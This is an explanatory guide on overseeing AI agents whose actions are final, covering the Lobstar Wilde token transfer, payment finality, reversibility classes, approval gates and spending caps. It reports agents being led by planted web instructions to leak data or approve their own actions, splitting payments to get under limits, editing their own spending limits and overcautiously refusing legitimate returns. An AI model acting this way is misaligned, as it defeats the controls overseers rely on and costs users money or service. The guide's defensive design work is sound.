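# Overseeing AI agents whose actions are final: approvals, delays, limits and emergency stops

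## How finality changes the oversight of an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a crypto wallet, a command shell or an email account, with little or no step-by-step instruction. Oversight of an agent is how people, or programs working for them, check, limit and stop its actions. With most software, much of this happens afterwards, when somebody reads the log, finds the mistake and undoes it. But some actions are final, meaning that they take effect at once and the person responsible has no right or means to reverse them. Examples are a blockchain transfer, an instant bank payment, a sent email and a deletion that includes the backups.

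### The mistaken transfer of February 2026

On February 22, 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X but sent its whole holding of a cryptocurrency token. The usual figure for the loss is about $250,000, which Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) attributes to the agent's own account of the event. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built the agent, values the tokens at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written as pashpashpash. An entry in a public incident database, OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), gives $441,000. According to Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, the stranger sold everything within about 15 minutes and got only around $40,000. The tokens were about five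 percent of all that existed, and selling that many in a thin market probably drove the price down.

By Pash's account, the agent sent the tokens by mistake, without being attacked. Strangers had created the token in the agent's name and given the agent the five percent. Later, a tool name longer than 200 characters made the agent's running conversation impossible to load, so Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up from old transcripts. From these it recovered its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged, but not the fact that it already owned some 52 million tokens. When somebody asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the entire balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

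Pash mentions no recourse. There was no card issuer to file a dispute with, and only the recipient could have sent the tokens back, which became unlikely once they were sold. The publicity set off a burst of trading in the token, and the agent's fee on each trade refilled the wallet, but no designer can plan on that.

Consumer agents that can make purchases, including OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, are now on general sale. Finder reviewed five retail investment platforms that introduced trading agents in 2026, and all five leave the risk of the agent's investment decisions with the customer.

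### From proposal to settlement

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model running in a loop. The model makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating this until it has finished the task or has to ask a person. The model also has a harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems it can reach.

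Each action inside that loop passes through four stages. It is *proposed* when the model produces a request, which is still only text, such as "send this many tokens to this address". It is *authorised* when something with the power to approve it does so, whether a rule in the harness, a person pressing a button or a signing key. It is *submitted* when the instruction leaves for the system that will carry it out, such as a bank, a mail server or a blockchain. It is *settled* when the transfer counts as done and the recipient owns what the agent sent. An email or a deletion does not settle in this financial sense, but it has an equivalent moment, when the message reaches the other inbox or the last copy disappears.

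A harness can put a check between the proposal and the authorisation. In Anthropic's products, for example, users can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. Lobstar Wilde could trade and send tokens on its own, so when it misread its balance, it proposed and submitted the resulting transaction with no one else involved.

### What happens on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator to correct an entry. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page of the documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, describes how a transaction is processed. The sender signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. The signature counts as proof of consent, so anyone who holds the key can spend the money. A computer on the network checks the signature and the balance, adds the transaction to a list of pending ones and passes it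 on. Validators are participants who have put up a deposit that the network can destroy if they are dishonest. Every 12 seconds the network picks one at random to gather pending transactions into a block, and the others re-run the transactions and vote on whether the block is valid.

The transaction is now included but not yet final. Ethereum groups its 12-second slots into epochs of 32 slots, each lasting 6.4 minutes. It finalises a block only after validators holding two-thirds of all deposits have voted for successive checkpoints, one per epoch, so finality arrives roughly 13 to 19 minutes after inclusion. An attacker would have to sacrifice at least a third of all deposited money to undo a finalised block.

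Finality differs considerably on other chains. Trail of Bits' *The Engineer's Guide to Blockchain Finality* (2023) explains that on Bitcoin and similar systems, a block never becomes strictly final; each later block just makes its removal less likely. Solana, where Lobstar Wilde held its money, took about 12.8 seconds to finalise a transaction at the time of the mistaken transfer, although Helius' *Alpenglow* notes that a provisional confirmation appeared after 500 to 600 milliseconds. An upgrade went live on October 21, 2026, and Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) gives the new target for finality as about 150 milliseconds.

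A sender mostly cannot use the gap between a transaction's inclusion in a block and its finality to undo a payment. Finality in the financial sense protects the recipient. Ethereum Foundation's *on settlement finality* (2016) describes it as the assurance that assets which legally belong to somebody will not stop being theirs because of a glitch in the ledger. The same post quotes the analyst Tim Swanson, who argued that public blockchains cannot definitively guarantee this and are therefore unreliable for settling financial instruments. Swanson may have been right in theory, but the remaining chance of reversal doesn't help someone who has paid the wrong person, because the sender cannot trigger it. An overseer should therefore treat a transfer as beyond recall once the signed transaction is sent, well before it becomes final on the network.

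Blockchains also hold programs called smart contracts, which *Introduction to smart contracts* describes as code and data stored at an address on the chain. A smart contract can hold a balance, it runs as programmed when somebody sends it a transaction, and by default nobody can delete it. A call to a contract is as hard to reverse as a payment, but a contract can also help with oversight by enforcing a spending limit or waiting period that the agent cannot bypass.

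### Cards and instant bank payments

Card payments feel instant, but the cardholder can dispute a charge long afterwards and may get the money back through a chargeback. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, by the payments blogger fintechpov, says this takes days to months, with no guarantee of success. A bank wire can be recalled, but doing so is difficult in practice.

An instant bank payment looks much like a card payment on a phone screen, but it is hard to reverse, like a blockchain transfer. The Federal Reserve defines it as one in which the recipient has the funds in near real time and the banks have already settled with each other. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* tells customers that payments over the two American systems, FedNow and Real-Time Payments, are final and irrevocable, and that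 they may not get back money sent to a wrong account number. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* says that US federal law protects consumers against transfers they did not authorise, but that consumers who are tricked by a scammer into authorising a payment cannot get a refund.

An agent connected to "payments" may have access to several systems with quite different consequences, and the difference may not be visible in the tool it calls.

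### Where protection has to go

Ordinary oversight depends heavily on being able to correct an action afterward. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lost an entire software feature when a computer crashed, then found that the coding agent could extract the code from its session logs. Refunds, backups and rollbacks also let a team correct problems after they happen. The team can therefore tolerate a fair number of mistakes, because most of them take only time to repair.

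Once the act is final, a log can still help explain what happened, but it no longer protects the money. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) contrast this with a chatbot, whose reader can spot and discard a wrong answer before anything outside the conversation changes. An agent, they add, usually goes ahead without recording the assumption it made to fill a gap or giving anyone a chance to object. They argue that developers' tests encourage this behavior, because a benchmark that scores only completed tasks gives full credit to an agent that guesses correctly and may give none to one that stops to ask.

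Developers can train against the tendency, and Anthropic says it does. But training a model to ask helps only when it detects a reason for doubt, and Lobstar Wilde's balance check had returned a clear number. Preventing errors like that one requires a safeguard that does not depend on the model asking.

One option is to check or delay a transaction before it settles. A reviewer who saw "tip of about $300" next to "52 million tokens" would have had a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reports a Federal Reserve rule that gives banks extra time to process instant payments they suspect are fraudulent, which works because the money has not yet arrived. But these checks catch only what they test for. In an example from fintechpov, an agent sends a payout in digital dollars to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The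 amount is normal, the address is on the approved list and a simulation correctly predicts that the transfer will succeed, but the recipient cannot reach the money.

A limit on size works even when nobody understands the agent's mistake. A cap of $500 a day, enforced by the wallet rather than by the agent's instructions, would have limited the loss from the February transfer to at most $500, whatever the agent had forgotten.

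The only remaining option is for someone else to intervene. This could be an exchange that still holds the recipient's account, a bank on the receiving side, or a recipient willing to return the funds. This can work, but the person responsible for the agent controls none of it and may have little time. In the Lobstar case, the tokens were gone within fifteen minutes.

### Speed, finality and size of loss

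Irreversibility, speed and the amount of money involved are separate properties of an agent's action, and a control that deals with one can be useless against another. People often confuse them by calling a risky action "irreversible" when they mean that it is fast or involves a lot of money.

A crash like the one that hit Willison is fast, but neither final nor large. The code vanished in an instant, but the stakes were modest and the code was restored from the logs. A $20 bitcoin payment to an exchange is small and slow to clear, but final. The Block's *What is block finality and why does it matter?* reports that exchanges typically wait for three to six blocks before crediting a deposit, which can take up to an hour. The sender cannot cancel the payment during that time. Now suppose that a purchasing agent puts $200,000 of duplicate orders on a company card over three months. The loss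 is large, but it builds up slowly enough for a monthly review to catch, and the company can dispute much of it or return the goods.

Faster monitoring would help considerably with the duplicate orders but not with the $20 payment. A backup can restore the code however quickly it disappeared. Problems arise when the properties combine, and small final actions can add up to a large loss without any one of them looking suspicious. fintechpov describes an agent that buys data from online services in a loop, each time making a tiny, final payment for results it cannot verify. Every payment falls within a limit on single transactions. If the results are worthless, the agent may repeat the error a thousand times before anyone checks, so a useful limit has to apply to the running total.

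### How common final actions are

The best public measurement suggests that final actions are rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) used the company's model Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other firms use to build on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

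The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. Claude also classified calls one at a time and could not distinguish real use from tests, so some of the financial trades in the sample may never have taken place. However, customers may have reviewers further downstream whom Anthropic cannot see, and the figure would miss them.

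The three percentages together don't show whether a human watches over most irreversible actions. About 27% of calls had no apparent human involvement, and the 0.8% that were irreversible could all be in that group or all outside it. Anthropic does report that human involvement falls as tasks get harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

Irreversible calls can carry much of the risk even when they are a small share of all calls. If reversible and irreversible calls go wrong equally often, the irreversible ones account for half of the expected loss when their mistakes cause 124 times as much loss on average (0.992 divided by 0.008), and 89% when they cause 1,000 times as much. Irreversible mistakes can be very large, as when Lobstar Wilde sent about 1,500 times the intended amount. Counting by calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them, and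 nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where agents make long runs of file edits. If a payments agent looks up forty records and then makes one transfer, that transfer moves all the money but is only 2.4% of the agent's calls.

Anthropic also studied whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed, and it advises against rules that would require a human to approve every action. This seems sensible for code, which people can test and review before release. But interrupting an agent after it has made an irreversible transfer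 can only prevent later transfers.

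## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

To stop a final action before it happens, a designer has to know which of the agent's actions are final. The designer first lists every tool the agent can call and the kinds of request it can make with each, then asks what anyone could restore if the call turned out to be a mistake.

A designer could have made a short list of what Lobstar Wilde, the trading agent that gave away its tokens, could undo before the agent ever ran. Reading old transcripts and checking a balance change nothing. The agent can mostly reverse a $300 token purchase by selling the tokens again for slightly less, though it could lose more if the purchase was large enough to move the price. It cannot take back tokens it has sent to a stranger.

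Much of the research on such lists concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application the user works in, called the host, forwards the agent's calls to the server.

### The five reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a default policy for how freely the agent may act.

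| Class | Criterion | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | The responsible party can put back the exact prior state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee |
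| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | Changing who can log in to an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act autonomously | Emailing a customer list to a stranger |

Under the rule "never act autonomously", a person can still authorise an R4 action. But for an agent that only makes payments, nearly every action that matters is R4, and the class doesn't distinguish a $300 tip from a $450,000 one, so the scheme also needs limits on amounts.

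The line between R1 and R2 matters most in practice, because the agent doesn't have to ask before taking actions below it. Exact restoration requires a full record of the prior state, existing authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may supply the record, but the user may still be unable to restore anything. A deleted public post fails the last condition because people may have read it. An action's class also depends on who is responsible for the agent, since an administrator may be able to restore a setting that an ordinary employee would have to ask someone else to restore.

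A tool often has several effects, and it is classed by the worst one. Rules can then lower the class for a particular request, but only if the request matches a form known to be harmless. Checking that a database query begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, is not enough, because the query can still call a function that changes data. Any call that the software does not recognise is classed as R4.

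### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They rated 333 as having no effect and 115, or 21.5%, as irreversible (R4), which is more than half of the 203 tools that change something. In Anthropic's sample of real use, only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of tools, each counted once however rarely anyone uses it, and the second is a share of calls.

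MCP already has its own labels. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes four optional hints that a server can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a hint is missing, the standard defaults to the riskiest value. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes and compared these with the registry's ratings for the 481 tools where they could verify both. The results differed for 118 tools. For 20 of them, the hints would have let the agent proceed where the registry required approval, and ten of those 20 were rated R4 in the registry but marked read-only in the hints. For another 41, the hints required approval where the registry did not. Some of the differences are unavoidable because the hints cannot mark an action as compensable.

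The comparison doesn't establish which labels are right, and the registry is still a draft. Its one review covered 150 tools and was done by Sufi, a coauthor, who mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Sufi rated 148 tools, matching the registry on 75 (50.7%), going higher on 67 and lower on six. Agreement was fairly high at the ends of the scale, with matches for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools. But of the 31 tools the registry placed in R1, the restorable class, Sufi kept only one there and moved the other 30 up, five of them to R4. Designers who borrow these labels therefore have the most reason to doubt R1, which is also the class that lets an agent change things without asking.

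To test the classes, the authors replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and counted where a gate would have paused for approval. In 949 runs, the material the agent read contained planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the authors could trace 29 of the successes to a particular action. A simple rule requiring approval before every change would have caught 18 of the 29. Their gate, which also tracks what the session has already read, would have caught all 29. On the 1,209 harmless runs, it would have paused for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule.

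The gain of 11 attacks depends entirely on how the gate treats web visits. Visiting a page sends its address to whoever runs the site, so an agent can leak a password by opening an address that contains it. The gate therefore rates a web visit as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. When web visits were counted as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18. All 11 extra attacks came from one group of tasks in a simulated workplace chat. The runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody reran an agent to see what it would have done after a refusal.

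Both gates would have interrupted the agent often. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, the session-aware gate would have interrupted 651 at least once. So the classes did not reduce the number of approvals in this test, though that is one of the main benefits a designer might hope for.

Some evidence from live agents suggests that gating actions by reversibility prevents damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had done correct work and were then falsely accused of error. Many deleted or reversed the work. A gate that withheld irreversible calls until the agent cited checkable evidence, or the user confirmed a second time, cut this over-correction by about 72%. A written rule requiring such evidence cut it by about 69% and left fewer false confessions than the gate did.

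### Deciding at the moment of action

Using a registry means deciding mostly in advance which actions can be undone. This works poorly for an agent that operates a web browser, because the same "click" can open a menu or submit an order.

In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Uploading a file is always irreversible and goes straight to the user for approval, while scrolling is never irreversible and runs immediately. Clicking a button is a "maybe", so the system sends the proposed click and the recent history to a second language model, which acts as a judge. The judge is instructed to check whether the action could have real-world consequences for safety or security, cause changes that are irreversible or hard to undo, affect data integrity or privacy, or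 affect other people. If the answer to any of these is yes or unclear, the user has to approve the action.

None of the team's 24 adversarial scenarios succeeded against the default configuration. However, that configuration also ran the agent in an isolated environment with no saved logins, so the result can't be credited to the action guard alone. With the protections switched off, planted instructions got the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. None of the evaluations measured how often the judge classified an action correctly. The judge reads the same history as the agent, so text planted on a web page can reach both.

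Sorting actions too cautiously also causes problems, because users have to approve actions that don't need it. In a study with 12 users, six thought that approval for adding an item to a shopping cart was unnecessary, while participants did want it for payments and emails. The six were right about the cart, because a user can easily remove the item.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a more concrete test, checking before each action whether a known sequence of steps would undo it. A human curator first records how each tool's effects could be reversed. One tool may exactly reverse another, a change may undo itself under a stated condition, or a further action may compensate at a named cost. The curator also marks tools that use up something irreplaceable or send something outside the system. In the airline example, rebooking a cancelled flight only compensates, because the customer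 gets a new reservation instead of the old one.

When the agent proposes a change, the software looks up the current state of the records and works backwards through the proposed calls, searching for an undo step for each. Each call gets a score between 0 and 1. If the undo step is an exact inverse, the score is the curator's confidence in it. If it is a compensating step, the score is that confidence multiplied by one minus the loss, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.81. A call with no undo step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest call, and the gate refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. The gate does not run the undo steps to check that they work.

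Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, the largest drop was 0.24. Even the airline gain is hard to attribute to the search. When Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, which the airline's tools lack, the gate behaved much like a refusal of all changes, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same tests.

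The log of 1,745 refusals suggests what went wrong in retail. The search found no undo sequence in 910 cases, and in 833 it encountered an effect outside the system. The calls refused most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have asked for. A low score is a better reason to ask the customer than to refuse the call. The benchmark measured completed tasks but not harm, so it cannot show whether the refusals prevented any losses.

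A designer can combine these methods by giving fixed classes to tools whose effects are known, using a model judge only where the effect depends on what is on the screen, and checking current records where an action can be undone only under certain conditions.

### Actions that look easier to undo than they are

Published schemes disagree most plainly about disclosure. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as something the agent can compensate for by sending a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi rate any intended delivery of content to an outsider as R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. The stricter rule seems right for oversight, because a correction does not remove what the reader has learned or done. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a buyer withdraws an offer after the supplier has acted on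 it, and the withdrawal does not undo the supplier's action.

The stricter rule has a gap, however, when a change triggers a notification as a side effect. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a change by how easily someone can undo it, though they acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even after forty guests have received the new time. It would be safer to count a notification as a disclosure whenever it reaches people outside the organisation.

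Whether a deletion can be undone depends on where the copies are. If a backup sits in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and the person responsible can restore from it, deleting the original may be R1. If the same call also removes the backups, it is R4. An agent can also cause a permanent loss in two steps. Deleting old backups leaves the live data untouched and may look like routine tidying, but if no other copy exists, a later deletion of the live data cannot be undone. The designer should therefore give deleting a backup the same class that deleting the data would have without that backup.

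Permissions work similarly. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in R3, and the owner can usually revoke a permission, but revoking it doesn't bring back what somebody took in the meantime. On many blockchains, a token holder can authorise a smart contract to spend tokens on the holder's behalf. The authorisation moves no tokens and the holder can cancel it, but a malicious contract can empty the wallet first with no further signature from the agent. A gate that checks only transfers would miss the authorisation that made the theft possible. A permission should therefore be classed by the worst thing the recipient could do before anyone would notice and revoke it. By that rule, permission to view a public calendar stays in a low class and permission to spend from a wallet is R4.

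The last hidden case is a harmless step that completes a harmful sequence. Searching a mailbox, reading a web page and sending a message to an approved service are each harmless on their own. But an agent that does all three can pick up a planted instruction from the page, find private data in the mailbox and send it out. Model Context Protocol concludes that the risk belongs to the whole session, so no label on a single tool can capture it. The session-aware gate in the replay is one answer, since it can raise the class of a call based on what the agent has already read.

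Sequences can also go wrong without an attacker. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within budget, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight for a trip that isn't happening. Retries can cause a similar problem. If a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and sending the request again may pay the invoice twice. A retry is safe only if the payment service recognises the repeated request or can report what happened to the original. A designer therefore has to classify common sequences as well as single calls, treating each sequence as only as reversible as its least reversible step.

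### Unknown tools and changed environments

An agent will often meet tools that nobody has classified. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and each server labelled either all of its tools or none. Designers also can't count on other software to ask for confirmation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry run without asking for confirmation on the server's side. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default, and in 39, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference to what happened.

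Treating every unlabelled tool as dangerous closes most of this gap. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found no enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs. If the applications required approval for every tool not marked as safe, the figure would fall to 5.4%. But among harmless tools that looked risky, the share that prompted the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. R4 is the right starting point for an unknown tool, but leaving many tools there would overwhelm the reviewer with requests.

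A workable procedure for moving a tool out of R4 is as follows.

1. Keep the tool behind an approval gate until someone has classified it.
2. Find out what it can change, whom it can reach and which credentials it uses, from its code or from trial calls on a test account. The description is a weak guide. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers and found that mismatches were widespread, including side effects that the description left out.
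3. Ask first whether the tool sends anything to an outsider or destroys anything irreplaceable, and only then whether an undo exists. Kang and colleagues give curators a table that runs in the opposite order and stops at the first match, so someone following it literally could record the undo and overlook the email that the tool also sends.
4. Try the undo with the credentials that will be available in practice, and try it again after somebody else has changed the same item. In their recovery experiments, Waghmare and Sufi found a documented undo that failed to restore everything in one common situation.
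5. Lower the class only for precisely defined requests, such as a transfer between two named accounts that the same owner controls.
6. Let a model draft the classification if that saves time, but have a person approve it before it takes effect.

The supplier's own label can still be useful for making a tool's classification stricter. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for agents that write their own tools, in which the software computes each tool's class from the effects the tool can have. A label may rate a tool's actions as harder to undo than those effects imply, but the system will not start if a label rates them as easier.

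An action's classification holds only for the environment in which someone checked it. If a company switched its payment provider from cards to instant bank transfers, payments the agent made through the same tool would become final instead of disputable. Shortening the backup retention period leaves less time to reverse a deletion, and a refund window can close while the agent is still working. Adding a tool can also change the risk of every other tool in the session.

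The designer should store each class with the conditions it depends on, including the tool's version, its credentials, the backup settings and any deadline for undoing the action. If a condition no longer holds when the agent makes a call, the call goes back to R4 until someone has checked it. Waghmare and Sufi apply a version of this rule to saved copies. If an action's R1 class depends on a saved copy, the system must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. Otherwise, the action returns to its original class. They also require a written reason for any manual change of class and do not allow anyone to lower the class of a disclosure.

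Designers can also change the environment to make an action easier to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only different tools, not a better model or prompt, can make an action easier to reverse once the agent has taken it. For example, a designer could replace a delete command with one that moves files to a trash folder the agent has no permission to empty. If the files are private and the owner can move them back, a call that used to be R4 becomes R1.

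## Capping what can be lost before anyone reacts

Sorting actions by whether they can be undone doesn't limit the size of a payment, so a payments agent also needs an exposure cap. The cap limits how much the agent can move or destroy in a given time, and something outside the agent enforces it, even while everyone is asleep.

### How much a cap lets through

Suppose a wallet allows at most C to leave in any rolling window of length w. Before each payment it adds up what has left during the last w, and it refuses a payment that would push the total above C. Now something goes wrong, and the people in charge need a response time T to stop it, counted from the first harmful payment. Divide T into stretches of length w. That gives floor(T/w) whole stretches (floor means rounding down) and one shorter remainder, and at most C can leave in each. The loss is therefore at most

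C × (floor(T/w) + 1).

With a cap of $500 per 24 hours and a response time of 15 minutes, the maximum loss is $500. If nobody notices for three days, the maximum rises to $2,000.

A limit on the size of each payment does not by itself cap the total loss, because the loss also depends on how many payments the agent can make within T. The table assumes that a faulty agent makes the largest payment it can every ten seconds.

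| Limit | 5-minute response | 10-hour night | 62-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per payment | $3,000 | $360,000 | $2,232,000 |
| $20 per payment | $600 | $72,000 | $446,400 |
| $500 per rolling hour | $500 | $5,500 | $31,500 |
| $2,000 per rolling 24 hours | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

Cutting the payment limit from $100 to $20 divides the loss by five, but leaving the agent alone overnight instead of reacting in five minutes multiplies it by 120. The hourly cap limits the loss most when people react quickly, and the daily cap limits it most overnight. A wallet can enforce both caps, and then the lower figure in each column applies.

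An agent can get around a per-payment limit by splitting a payment. If the limit is $1,000, it can send $5,000 as five payments of $1,000. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent trying to finish its task may try smaller amounts after a refusal. Splitting can also keep each payment below the threshold for human approval. A cap on total spending over a period counts all the payments together, but the agent can still split the total across two wallets if each has its own cap. Base's *Call a paid service*, a guide for developers on the Base blockchain, recommends a durable cap on total spending across processes. A counter kept in one program's memory misses what other programs spend and may start again from zero after a restart.

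The bound also depends on whether the wallet's limit covers a fixed period or a rolling window. Many wallets use fixed periods. In an example from MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes*, Bob may spend 10 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar) of Alice's money a day, and the allowance resets each period. Bob can spend 10 just before the reset and 10 just after, so a fixed period can add one more C to the bound. A dollar cap on a thinly traded token is also only as reliable as the price the wallet uses. Estimates of Lobstar Wilde's loss, for example, differ widely for the same tokens.

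Caps help most when a few very large losses make up much of the total, as seems to be the case with thefts from blockchain protocols. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 705 exploits and found that losses were heavy-tailed, with an exponent of about 1.33. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with that exponent, capping every loss at ten times the smallest would affect fewer than 5% of incidents but cut the average loss by about 35%. Losses from agents' mistakes may be distributed differently, though Lobstar Wilde's tip suggests that they have a long tail too.

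### Who can lift the limit

A limit written into the agent's prompt does not bind the agent, which can lose it from memory or follow a contrary instruction planted on a web page. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to let agents buy things for people. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing planted instructions is infeasible and treats every language model in a transaction as a potential attacker.

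The software around the model can count more reliably. Coinbase, a crypto company, offers a client for x402, a protocol programs use to pay for web resources. The example in Coinbase's *Configure Your x402 Client* allows 0.01 USDC per payment and 0.05 USDC in 24 hours. The client reserves the amount before paying and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unclear, so a payment that times out still counts against the budget. These limits would stop many honest mistakes, but they sit in the developer's own program, and an agent that can edit files on that machine may be able to raise them. Coinbase doesn't offer these controls in Python, so a team that rewrote its agent in Python would have to rebuild them.

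A wallet service can enforce limits that the agent can't override. In *x402 agent spending controls*, Fireblocks, which manages digital assets for companies, describes a setup in which the agent never holds a private key. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks first checks the amount, the total for the hour or day, and the recipient. These rules hold even if an intruder controls the agent's machine. A smart contract can enforce similar limits on the blockchain itself, rejecting an excessive payment no matter who submits it. In AP2, the merchant and the payment companies do the checking.

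A limit outside the agent doesn't help much if one administrator can change it, because anyone who deceives that person or steals their login can remove the limit and take the money. The attackers who stole from the trading platform Drift switched off its withdrawal limits. Fireblocks recommends requiring two approvers for any change to a policy. Circle, the company behind USDC, confirms each address rule with a one-time code sent by email, according to its *Custom policies*. That works only if the agent cannot read the mailbox, and an assistant with access to its owner's email may well be able to.

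One person should be able to cut an agent's payment limit to zero at once, because a false alarm only delays some payments. Raising the limit should require at least two people.

### Recipients, balances and keys

An allow-list names the recipients an agent may pay, so it blocks a transfer to a fraudster's address whatever the amount. Circle applies its lists to token approvals as well as transfers, so the agent cannot get around the list by authorising an unlisted contract to take the money later.

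Allow-lists suit an agent with a stable set of suppliers. They would have been useless for Lobstar Wilde, which regularly tipped strangers. They also can't help when a listed supplier has been hacked, or when the agent pays the right address on the wrong blockchain. And if an allow-list includes a marketplace where anyone can sell, the agent can pay almost anyone.

The simplest cap is a separate account with little money in it, because the agent can't spend more than it holds. Fireblocks advises giving each agent its own account, funding it to a working budget and refilling it on a schedule, which works like a cap with fixed periods. If software refills the account whenever it runs low, the agent can drain the main account through it. Other people's deposits can also raise the balance, as when strangers put a fortune in Lobstar Wilde's wallet, so the account needs a rule that moves any excess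 to an account the agent cannot use.

Keys can carry limits too. A session key is a secondary key that can act for an account only for a set time or purpose. One that can call a contract's deposit function but not its withdrawal function cannot be used to empty the account, even if the key is stolen. Expiry also limits T, which no spending cap does. If the key stops working at 7 p.m., when the last employee leaves, the night column of the table no longer applies. A key valid for 30 days limits T much less.

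Smart contracts can also limit how often someone calls them. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (Callens, Meghji and Gorzny, 2024) identifies 16 exploits from 2023, with losses of about $136 million, that such limits could have prevented. The paper notes that a person often can't press a pause button in time, and can never do so between two steps of the same transaction. But over half of the losses came from one case, Curve, where a compiler bug had disabled the contract's existing guard against repeated calls. Developers therefore need to test a limit in code by trying to exceed it.

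### What the user signs in current payment systems

In AP2, a user who is present sees the finished cart and signs that exact purchase. Otherwise, the user signs an "open mandate" in advance, which sets the conditions under which the agent may buy. The conditions can specify merchants, acceptable items, a price range, a total budget, a schedule for repeated payments and a range of dates. The user approves them on a screen that no language model controls. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the matching private key.

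Later the agent signs the finished purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the conditions. Any condition their software doesn't recognise counts as failed, and they can send the purchase back to the user for direct approval. In an example from the documentation, the user lets the agent buy one pair of sneakers from one merchant within an hour for up to $200, and the agent buys them for $199.

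The budget is harder to enforce than the price, because somebody has to add up the earlier payments. AP2 forbids the agent's side from signing a second purchase under a mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The payment companies *may* reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. A designer should ask the payment provider whether it adds up earlier payments before relying on the budget as a limit. The units are also worth testing, because AP2 defines the maximum in a price range as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives 100.50. Confusing dollars with cents could make a cap a hundred times too high.

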